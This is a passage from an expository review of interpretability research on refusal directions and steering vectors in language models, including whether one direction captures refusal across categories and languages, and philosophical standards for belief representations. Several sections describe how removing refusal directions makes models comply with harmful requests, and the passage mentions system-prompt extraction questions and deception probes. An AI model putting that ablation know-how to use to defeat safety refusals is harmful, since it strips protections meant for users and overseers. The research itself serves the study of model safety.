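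λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in it should have both properties. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), whose second part could work against the first. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cones became less effective, especially in smaller models.

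A single mechanism could produce a cone, even though a cone may suggest several. Suppose the later layers respond only to an activation's position along r = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between b₁ and b₂. Every vector in the cone has a positive component along r, so adding any of them makes refusal more likely. Removing b₁ from an activation that lies along r halves its position along r, which might prevent a refusal. In a five-dimensional cone with r in the middle, removing b₁ would reduce that position by only a fifth, which fits the finding that the weakest directions get weaker.

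Perpendicularity doesn't show that b₁ and b₂ are independent either. Removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but what a later layer adds along the other may depend on the one removed. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 10), where the first coordinate is the component along v, the second is now the component along r, and the third stands for everything else. A later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 3, 10), whose cosine with r is 0.28. If we remove v beforehand, the activation is (0, 1, 10) both before and after that layer, and its cosine with r is only 0.10.

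Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that was perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore define a stricter condition than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer studied.

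When they penalised violations of this condition during the search, they still found several directions that each affected refusal much more than random directions did, though those found later had weaker effects. Removing several of these directions together affected refusal more than removing one, but combining differences in means from several layers brought no improvement.

This is better evidence for more than one mechanism than the cones are. An optimiser can find directions that work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding text to the prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, so the input can at least affect it. However, they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they think may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their condition for independence also concerns only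 how strongly the model expresses each direction, so two directions can meet it and still feed the same decision.

### Different reasons to refuse

Chat models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that require abilities they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, professional advice, unsupported requests and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

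A cosine of 0.5 is hard to interpret here because most of the directions start from the same set of benign prompts. Suppose the mean activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and benign prompts are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the benign mean to the other two meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. The two directions might share a refusal component, but they might also share whatever distinguishes that set of benign prompts from everything else.

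Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on both kinds. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since directions can't differ much once the model refuses almost everything. At lower steering strengths, refusals rose a little more slowly with the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests. But in Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left refusals about where they had started, at 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones.

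The directions did change the wording of the refusals. The direction fitted on questions that treat the model as human made the model stress that it wasn't human, and the direction fitted on incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences between them than adding them did. With the safety direction removed, the models refused few requests on safety grounds but still declined about 30–50% of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. Removing a direction fitted on a mixture of all eleven categories affected refusals much more broadly. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a substantial shared component, though averaging also contributes to the broader effect. If eleven directions of equal length all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of 0.74 with each of them.

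Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, each with its own direction. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small set of features recurred across the categories, and a larger set appeared in only one or a few. Some of the shared features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another, so a shared feature may not have one clear meaning.

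Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" They trained a linear classifier to distinguish each kind of prompt from neutral questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. With only ten prompts per category and 3,584 dimensions, a classifier can separate the examples perfectly whatever they are about, so evidence that these directions affect the model's behavior has to come from interventions.

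Those interventions were selective. Suppressing the features most associated with harmful requests lowered the refusal rate on those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about its instructions. Suppressing the features for questions about its instructions lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 100% to 35%, but only to 95% on harmful requests. Suppressing random features had no effect. However, a second measure showed that the model mostly replaced its formal refusals to disclose its instructions with evasive answers. With about 20 prompts of each kind, the change in how far it complied was small enough to be chance.

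The directions also carried information about how to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova added the difference in means for harmful requests to questions about the model's instructions, the model still refused, but words and phrases about safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase is more formulaic wording. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

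### Judging a request and refusing it

A model that refuses a harmful request may first represent that the request is harmful and then, separately, that it will refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these representations at two tokens: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They used the model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first token were close to those for other harmful requests, while its activations at the second were close to those for other requests it answered.

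Adding either a harmfulness direction from the first token or a refusal direction from the second made models refuse harmless requests. But the two directions are quite different: Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of around 0.1 between them in Llama 2. To find out what each direction changes, they followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

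The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the model gave an affirmative answer, the opposite of what a general push towards refusing would produce. The result for the refusal direction is weaker. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that the experiment counts "No" as a refusal, although a model that says "No" has answered the question. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may elicit words of refusal in a fairly shallow way. If so, it could produce "No" however the model judged the request, and the test doesn't show that the judgement stayed the same.

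Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. All their interventions increased refusal. They fitted a harm direction on harmful and benign prompts, and a refusal direction on answers in which the model had refused or complied. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. The refusal direction separated refusals from other answers well, but steering with it changed at most one answer in five.

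This need not contradict Arditi and colleagues, because the two "refusal directions" come from different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction could well contain some of what Kompella and Mahajan call harm. If we name directions by their effect on behaviour, the name "refusal direction" fits the harm direction better in Sarvam-30B.

Harm may be only part of what refusal depends on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. As more of the moral content was swapped, the effect on the model's moral judgements grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content.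 A similar test on Llama suggested that its refusals depend on broader moral content, so models may differ in which judgements lead to refusal.

### Which changes of context does the direction survive?

The best evidence of stability comes from translated prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Directions fitted in English, German, Chinese or Thai changed refusal in nearly all the languages (effect transfer), and vectors fitted in different languages were roughly parallel (vector stability).

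Gemma-2-9B complied with 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 8% in every other language tested. Adding the English refusal direction lowered the Yoruba rate to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages that have relatively little training data.

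| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them, yet the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir. Comparing vectors at one layer would have been misleading, because the Bashkir vectors most resembled the English direction several layers later, and the Tajik vectors several layers earlier.

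Transfer in the other direction was much worse. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction lowered refusals in Belarusian from about 75% to 28%. Removing it had no effect in Tajik, but the model refused only 8% of harmful requests in that language to begin with, so refusals had little room to fall. Still, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts should contain less of a refusal signal if the model answers nearly all the harmful ones too. Ivanova tested only one model and used machine translations that no native speaker checked.

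Other changes of context matter even in English. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction had much less effect in Llama-2 models when the prompt included the developer's default safety guidelines, whereas in Qwen the default prompt made little difference. Zhong and Li (2026) report in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that the persona a model adopts can determine whether a refusal signal affects the answer at all. The harmfulness signal seems more robust in one respect. Zhao and colleagues found that it stayed largely unchanged after a model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, so it could still be used to detect such requests.

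The refusal direction may even carry over to another kind of network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a rotation that maps the refusal direction of a transformer, the usual design for language models, into a state-space model, where it still controlled refusal. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. For any two directions, some rotation maps one onto the other, so this result would be most impressive if the researchers fitted the rotation without examples of refusal.

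### One concept, several, or a shared output stage?

These results allow at least three interpretations. Refusal could be one concept that researchers can influence through many directions. It could be several concepts that we call by the same name. Or the model could classify requests in different ways, such as harmful or incomplete, and these classifications could feed a shared stage that produces the refusal.

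The first reading explains the cones and the transfer between languages, but it does not easily explain selective removal, because interfering with a single concept of refusal should affect every kind of refusal. The second reading easily explains selective removal. Both the second and third readings can explain why adding almost any category's direction makes a model refuse almost anything, since this would happen whether each judgement has its own route to refusal or all the judgements share one.

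A simple example shows how a shared stage could fit most of the evidence. Suppose a model adds up signals for harm, for questions about hidden instructions and for missing information, and refuses if the total is above 1. Adding 1.5 to any signal causes a refusal. Removing the harm signal doesn't affect whether the model refuses a question about the system prompt. If a harmful request produces two separate harm signals of 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 1.3, and removing either one brings it below 1. Several representationally independent directions could therefore each be necessary for the same refusal, even though the model makes only one final decision.

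Khindkar and Povarova tried to distinguish separate mechanisms from a shared stage by repeating their suppression experiment at three depths. Suppressing the features for harmful requests had almost no effect at the early layer, mainly affected refusals of harmful requests at the middle layer, and affected both kinds of refusal at the late layer. Suppressing the features for questions about the model's instructions already had some effect at the early layer. Khindkar and Povarova think these different profiles favour two mechanisms. But different judgements could form at different depths and still feed a shared stage, and the late result is what we would expect if they did. The late features for harmful requests were also mostly about apologies and warnings, which any refusal might contain. The experiment covered too few layers and prompts to be conclusive, but the evidence seems to lean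 towards a shared stage.

That stage is probably not completely shared, since different directions produce different styles of refusal. Results from Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, also suggest this. Its harm directions in English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.9 in the middle of the network. But the overlap between the languages' sets of subnetworks most associated with harm fell from 0.43 in the middle to 0.03 at the last layer, where 1 means identical sets. A judgement that languages share may therefore lead to refusal through partly different subnetworks.

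A more direct test would use harmless requests. Researchers could add each category's direction at an early layer and hold the supposed shared signal in later layers at its usual value for requests the model answers. If the added directions stopped causing refusals, their effects must normally pass through that signal. If some still caused refusals, the model would have another route to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* supplies eleven directions for this test.

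## Does steering along a direction have the same effect in every context?

The English refusal direction also worked in other languages, though unevenly. Testing whether an effect transfers like this checks both that the direction has a causal effect and that the effect is stable across contexts. Steering in a product also requires this transfer, because users will write prompts that weren't used to fit the vector.

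### Vectors that steer the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets focused on one trait each, such as willingness to let people change the model's goals. The steering vector for each trait was the difference in means.

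Tan and colleagues measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The model's leaning is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the leanings. They call the slope of this line steerability. If the leaning rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

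A vector's average slope can make it look effective even when it has the opposite of the intended effect on some questions. For example, slopes of 3 and −1 on two questions average to 1. In several of the datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

Some of this variation came from the labels on the answers. In some datasets, vectors worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when fitting the vectors, so an imbalance in the data doesn't explain this. A general tendency to answer A doesn't explain it either, because that would shift the leaning equally at every steering strength and leave the slope unchanged.

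They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and steered with vectors fitted without those instructions or with opposite ones. Traits that were easy to steer before mostly still were, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But the effects were weaker on average, and for several traits the vectors failed to generalise. Transfer also tended to be worse when the prompts used for fitting and steering produced different behaviour without steering, although the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

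Tan and colleagues also explain why success in one context is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range, so a steering vector can work on prompts like those used to make it even if the model has no single direction for the trait. If the hypothesis is true, the vector should also work on very different prompts.

### What predicts a reliable vector?

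In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) fitted vectors on 36 similar datasets with seven styles of training prompt, then applied them all to the same plain test questions in Llama-2-7B. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no style steered clearly better than the others. About a third of the answers shifted opposite to the intended direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

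Vectors with the same average effect can still affect individual questions differently, so researchers who compare only averages may conclude too quickly that two vectors are interchangeable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, the effects of vectors from different prompt styles were much less correlated across individual questions than across whole datasets. Vectors from prompts with five worked examples tended to do best on questions where many of the others did worst.

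Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would steer reliably. Each question gives an arrow from the activation on one answer to the activation on the other, and the steering vector is the average of these arrows. The first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the arrows and the steering vector. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (3, −4) have an average of (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The second coordinates cancel, so the average has length 3 although each arrow has length 5. The arrows were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable of the 36 datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

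The second measure is separability, which is the distance between the two class means along the steering vector divided by the spread within each class. When the classes overlap heavily, a steering vector of fixed size is the right size for few of the examples.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well. To find out why, they generated artificial activations that contained a known concept direction mixed with many others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how near the difference in means came to the known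 direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering works to the extent that the data recover the true direction. But they built a true direction into their artificial activations, so the experiment can't show that a trait that steers badly has one. Like Braun and colleagues, they also tested each vector on questions from the dataset that produced it. The measures therefore predict whether a vector works in its original context, but it is less clear that they predict whether it transfers to other contexts.

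Some failures may come from a poor choice of layer. Tan and colleagues steered Llama at layer 13 for every trait, as did Braun and colleagues. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer and strength for each concept. They conclude that a useful single direction often exists but can take many trials to find.

Robertson and colleagues also found that no single direction fits some concepts well. For each concept, they computed activation differences for five pairs of contrasting instructions on each of 100 questions. For some concepts, the five differences pointed in similar directions on any one question, but that shared direction changed from question to question. The more it changed, the longer the search took (a correlation of 0.44) and the worse the best result was (−0.46). For these concepts, the average vector is a compromise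 between directions that each suit particular questions.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits the effect of a small push along a vector into three factors, which helps explain why the same vector can have different effects in different contexts. The paper measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

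Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The matrix J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each entry of the activation. A small push v then changes the logits by about Jv, and it changes the concept's total probability by about

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its probability in p.

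- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output at all. A push that raises every logit equally has zero capacity, because the probabilities stay the same.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how easily the concept's probability can move in this context. If that probability is P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.
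- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is how far the push favours the concept's tokens over the others. It can be negative.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, "cannot", "Sure" and "The", and only "cannot" expresses refusal. Here is what one vector might do in two contexts.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "cannot", "Sure", "The" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Change in their logits per unit of steering | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
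| Capacity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Responsiveness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alignment | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Change in probability of "cannot" per unit | +0.10 | −0.08 |

The vector raises the logit of "cannot" by the same amount in both contexts. In the second context, it raises the logit of "The" by twice as much, and "The" was already likely, so "cannot" loses probability. If "cannot" had started at a probability of 0.0001, responsiveness would have been only 0.01, and even a well-aligned vector would have changed that probability very little at first.

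#### How the factors vary

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space. At a typical point in a text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Differences in means had 90% more capacity than random directions, while probes had only 38% more. This may partly explain why the best probe is often a poor steering vector.

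Responsiveness limited the effect of every kind of push. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Pushing along random directions produced the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context.

Shafran and Geva studied alignment by computing the direction that would best promote each concept at various points in eight neutral texts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly perpendicular. The best direction from one context kept at most 40% of the possible alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. Work on dual steering had already shown that the right vector at a model's last step depends on the current prediction, and these results extend that finding to earlier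 layers.

Shafran and Geva's results don't rule out a fixed direction that works across contexts, because they compared each context's best direction with those from other contexts but didn't look for the best compromise among them. Suppose the best direction is (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another, and the effect in each context depends only on movement along its best direction. The two directions have a cosine of −0.8, so steering along either one in the other's context has the opposite of the intended effect. But (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.32 with both, so it helps in both contexts, with about a third of the best possible effect.

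Next, they steered with differences in means on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases where each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering suppressed the concept. For very small pushes, the formula guarantees that a low factor makes the effect small, so the result is informative mainly because it held for the larger pushes used in practice. Such cases are also common, since exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases they compared.

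The best place to push can also be earlier than the final token. Given "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push along the direction for green had the most capacity at the final token, but its alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final token.

#### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used capacity to build probes that steer better. They averaged the model's sensitivity over many contexts, kept the 128 directions the output was most sensitive to, and trained a linear probe on only those directions. They call this a causal probe.

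A language model graded the steered text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so directions that affect the output also contained most of the information the ordinary probes used for detection.

Causal probes often steered about as well as differences in means, so the method mostly fixes a weakness of probes. It gives one vector that detects well and steers fairly well. It also uses the same 128 directions in every context, which suggests that the directions a model is sensitive to overlap a good deal across contexts.

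### When the effect depends on the test questions

Nguyen and colleagues steered models to mention hints in their written reasoning. They distinguish whether steering works at all in a new setting from whether a vector built in one setting works as well in a second setting as a vector built in the second.

Steering worked in few settings. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but by only 10 points on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In Gemma-3 4B, it had almost no effect on all three benchmarks. The effect also depended on the kind of hint. On GPQA, steering the 12B model raised mentions of an unethical insider tip by 18 points, but mentions of a hint about how the grader worked by only 1 point.

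Probe accuracy didn't predict these differences. The probe for mentioning the grader hint was slightly better than the one for the insider tip, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.64. There were only four hints and none of the probes was good, so this isn't strong evidence that detection and steering are unrelated.

Where steering worked, it transferred well. When Nguyen and colleagues moved a vector to another question set, its effect there correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built on that set, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on its original set. For moves between hints, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. Measuring both effects on the same questions inflates the higher figures. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, those figures fell to 0.75 and 0.41, but they calculate that noise from the smaller samples could account for the rest of the gap.

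The steering layer differed between settings, which makes it hard to compare the vectors' effects in their original settings. But each vector kept the same layer when applied to other settings, so the choice of layer can't explain why a vector worked better on some question sets than on others.

The vector also seems to have changed the intended behaviour. On MMLU, among answers that followed the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. The model followed the hint about as often as before, so steering hadn't simply made it attend more to the hint.

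### Is it the drug or the patient?

The effect of a steering vector depends on the rest of the activations and on all the later layers, just as the effect of a drug depends on the patient's body. A drug can work even if it helps some patients more than others. Similarly, on Woodward's account, a relationship can be causal without being stable across all background conditions.

A steering effect that is constant on one scale can vary on another. If a vector always adds 1 to the logit of "yes" relative to "no", it might raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73% in one context, but only from 1% to 2.7% in a second and from 99% to 99.6% in a third. Someone who measured probabilities would find a strong effect in the first context and almost none in the other two.

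Researchers can also predict some of the variation. Shafran and Geva used their formula to choose a quarter of the token positions and steered only there. Compared with applying the same vector at random positions, this improved the results in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

The analogy works less well when the effect changes sign. It would be misleading to call a drug a cure if it cured half of the patients and harmed the other half, and nobody knew which half was which. Steering is in roughly this position on the datasets where half of the answers moved the wrong way. Robertson and colleagues' rotating directions are also a problem for the drug view, because they suggest that different inputs need different vectors.

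Steering along a concept's direction should sometimes have opposite effects in different contexts. If a model uses the truth to choose its lies, for example, steering toward "true" should make it say "true" when it is honest and "false" when it is lying. A direction that made it say "true" in both cases would have a more consistent effect, but it would be a worse candidate for the model's concept of truth. The direction's role in the computation should stay the same, and that may require its effect on the output to vary.

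*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a failure of invariance. The experiment kept the task fixed but changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect didn't reverse with the labels, and part of it still promoted the same label token, whichever answer that token now stood for.

To tell whether a weak steering effect in a new context is due to the vector or the context, researchers can compare the transferred vector with one fitted in that context. Tan and colleagues divide the transferred vector's steerability by the local vector's. If both vectors score 0.5, the ratio is 1, and the weak effect is better explained by the context than by the transferred vector. If the transferred vector scores 0.5 and the local one scores 2, the ratio is 0.25, and the transferred vector is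 missing something that the model could have responded to. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, transferred vectors did about as well as local ones, which favours the context explanation.

A ratio of 1 is less reassuring if the local vector is badly fitted. Shafran and Geva's best local directions are a stricter benchmark, but we shouldn't expect any fixed vector to match a direction computed for one point in one text. It would be fairer to compare the fixed vector with the best single vector for many contexts. If even that best vector did much worse than the local ones, the case against a single direction would be strong.

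A vector can also pass every test of transfer and still be mislabeled. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compared vectors built to make models reason from rival ethical theories, such as Kant's, and found that one could stand in for another. What these vectors shared had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with what vectors for an economic and a legal perspective shared, so much of it wasn't specific to ethics, and it may be closer to a general request to take some perspective. Prompting the models to take a particular perspective did produce that perspective, so the models could distinguish the theories.

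## Must a model represent a concept the same way everywhere?

So far, a direction's failure in a new context has counted as evidence against calling it the model's concept. This assumes that a model with a concept would represent it the same way in every context. Philosophers who write about representation in language models mostly don't require that, although one proposal about belief does.

### What makes an activation a representation

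In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for internal states that stand for something and help explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from their work. Activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to do its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

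The last criterion lets representations explain mistakes. In Harding's invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the word is a noun.

If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information. Ablation is the obvious way to test whether the model uses it, but an activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might decode the activation. An edit has to reduce the information available to every plausible probe while leaving the rest of the activation alone. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary, but she doesn't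 fully settle which probes are plausible. Boxo and colleagues found many deception directions, so removing one isn't enough, because another probe can recover the property from what is left.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a philosophical reason for testing how a model uses a state. What a state represents depends both on what produces it and on what the system is set up to do with it. Training can set up a system to use a state in a particular way, just as evolution can.

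Harding defines her criteria for one task at a time, so none of them addresses a change of context. A model could represent deception with one set of activations when it plays a character who lies and with a quite different set when it underperforms on purpose.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto can help explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it should also help explain how they get between any other two points in the city. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it.

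Yetman is right that a representation confined to one task explains little. But a representation can be used across many tasks without being encoded the same way in each. A driver could cross Toronto just as well with an atlas whose pages each had their own scale and symbols, given the key to every page. Yetman seems to accept this, and suggests that requiring uniformity may suit an account of belief but not of representation in general.

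Yetman also rejects Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, and one who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. These cases show that accuracy and success don't always go together, which weakens Harding's reason for the criterion, but neither is an example of a representation that couldn't be wrong.

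If a truth probe classifies a false statement as true in a new context, the model may be encoding truth differently there, or it may be using the same code and be mistaken about the statement. The model's behaviour can help distinguish these cases. If it later reasons as if the statement were true, it is probably mistaken. If it treats the statement as false, the code has probably changed, or the probe never measured it properly.

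### Four standards for belief

After writing *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Herrmann and Levinstein asked what a successful lie detector would have to find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model outputs. They propose four standards, which a candidate can meet to varying degrees.

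- **Accuracy.** The tags should mostly be right where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, so "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is no use to them.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a sentence shouldn't change its tag, and the tags should respect logic and probability. The same method should also work on combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd.
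- **Uniformity.** The same decoding scheme should work in every subject. If truth lies along d for statements about cities and along −d for statements about numbers, that counts as two schemes.
- **Use.** The model should use the tags as one uses beliefs. Suppose it is raining and the model can recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes it tag "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should switch to the newspaper.

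Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's first two criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein think her third criterion adds nothing here, because anything that can tag sentences as true can also tag false ones as true. They also think use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because the effect an edit should have depends on whether the model is honest or lying.

Harding's list doesn't include uniformity, but Herrmann and Levinstein give more than one reason for including it in theirs. One is that if a model represents belief the same way in every subject, a probe fitted on settled questions can also read the model's beliefs about questions nobody can answer yet, which are often the ones we care about. They also say that uniformity makes sense if we are looking for a single representation of belief. A model might instead track truth piecemeal. They grant that such a model would have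 beliefs in some sense, but without one belief-like representation behind them.

They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meaning that it ensures the representation is useful to us. What counts as uniform can therefore change as methods improve. If we had a theory of which layer to check for each kind of sentence, a model that stored its verdicts at different layers could still count as highly uniform.

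This makes the first reason a poor guide to what is inside the model. On their view, a model could fail the standard today and pass it next year with the same weights, because researchers had learned where to look. But a representation can exist before anyone knows how to read it. The second reason does concern the model, but it is close to true by definition, because a single representation has to be single. It doesn't explain why belief should need a single representation.

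A better reason to expect a model to represent a concept the same way everywhere is that this makes its judgments easier to combine. Suppose it has to judge the sentence "Paris is in France and seven is greater than two", and it stores truth along d for places and along −d for numbers. If both parts are true, their positions along d are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. If both are false, the positions are −1 and 1, which also add up to 0. A later layer that only added the positions couldn't distinguish two truths from two falsehoods. The model would have to convert one of the judgments first, or use a more complicated rule.

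So a model that reasons across subjects may benefit from representing its verdicts in a common form where it combines them, but this doesn't require the same form at every layer or in subjects it never needs to combine.

### Several codes for one concept

People may well use several codes for one concept. According to the triple-code model, an influential theory in psychology, the brain represents numbers as digits, as words and as positions on a mental number line. In this model, each code has its own neural basis, and the brain converts between them as needed. Nobody concludes from this that people lack a concept of number. If the theory is right, the ability to convert one code into another does much to unite the concept.

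Language models also show signs of local codes, such as truth directions that work only in some domains and refusal directions that vary with the reason for refusing. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves cite the difference between plain and negated statements as weak evidence against uniformity.

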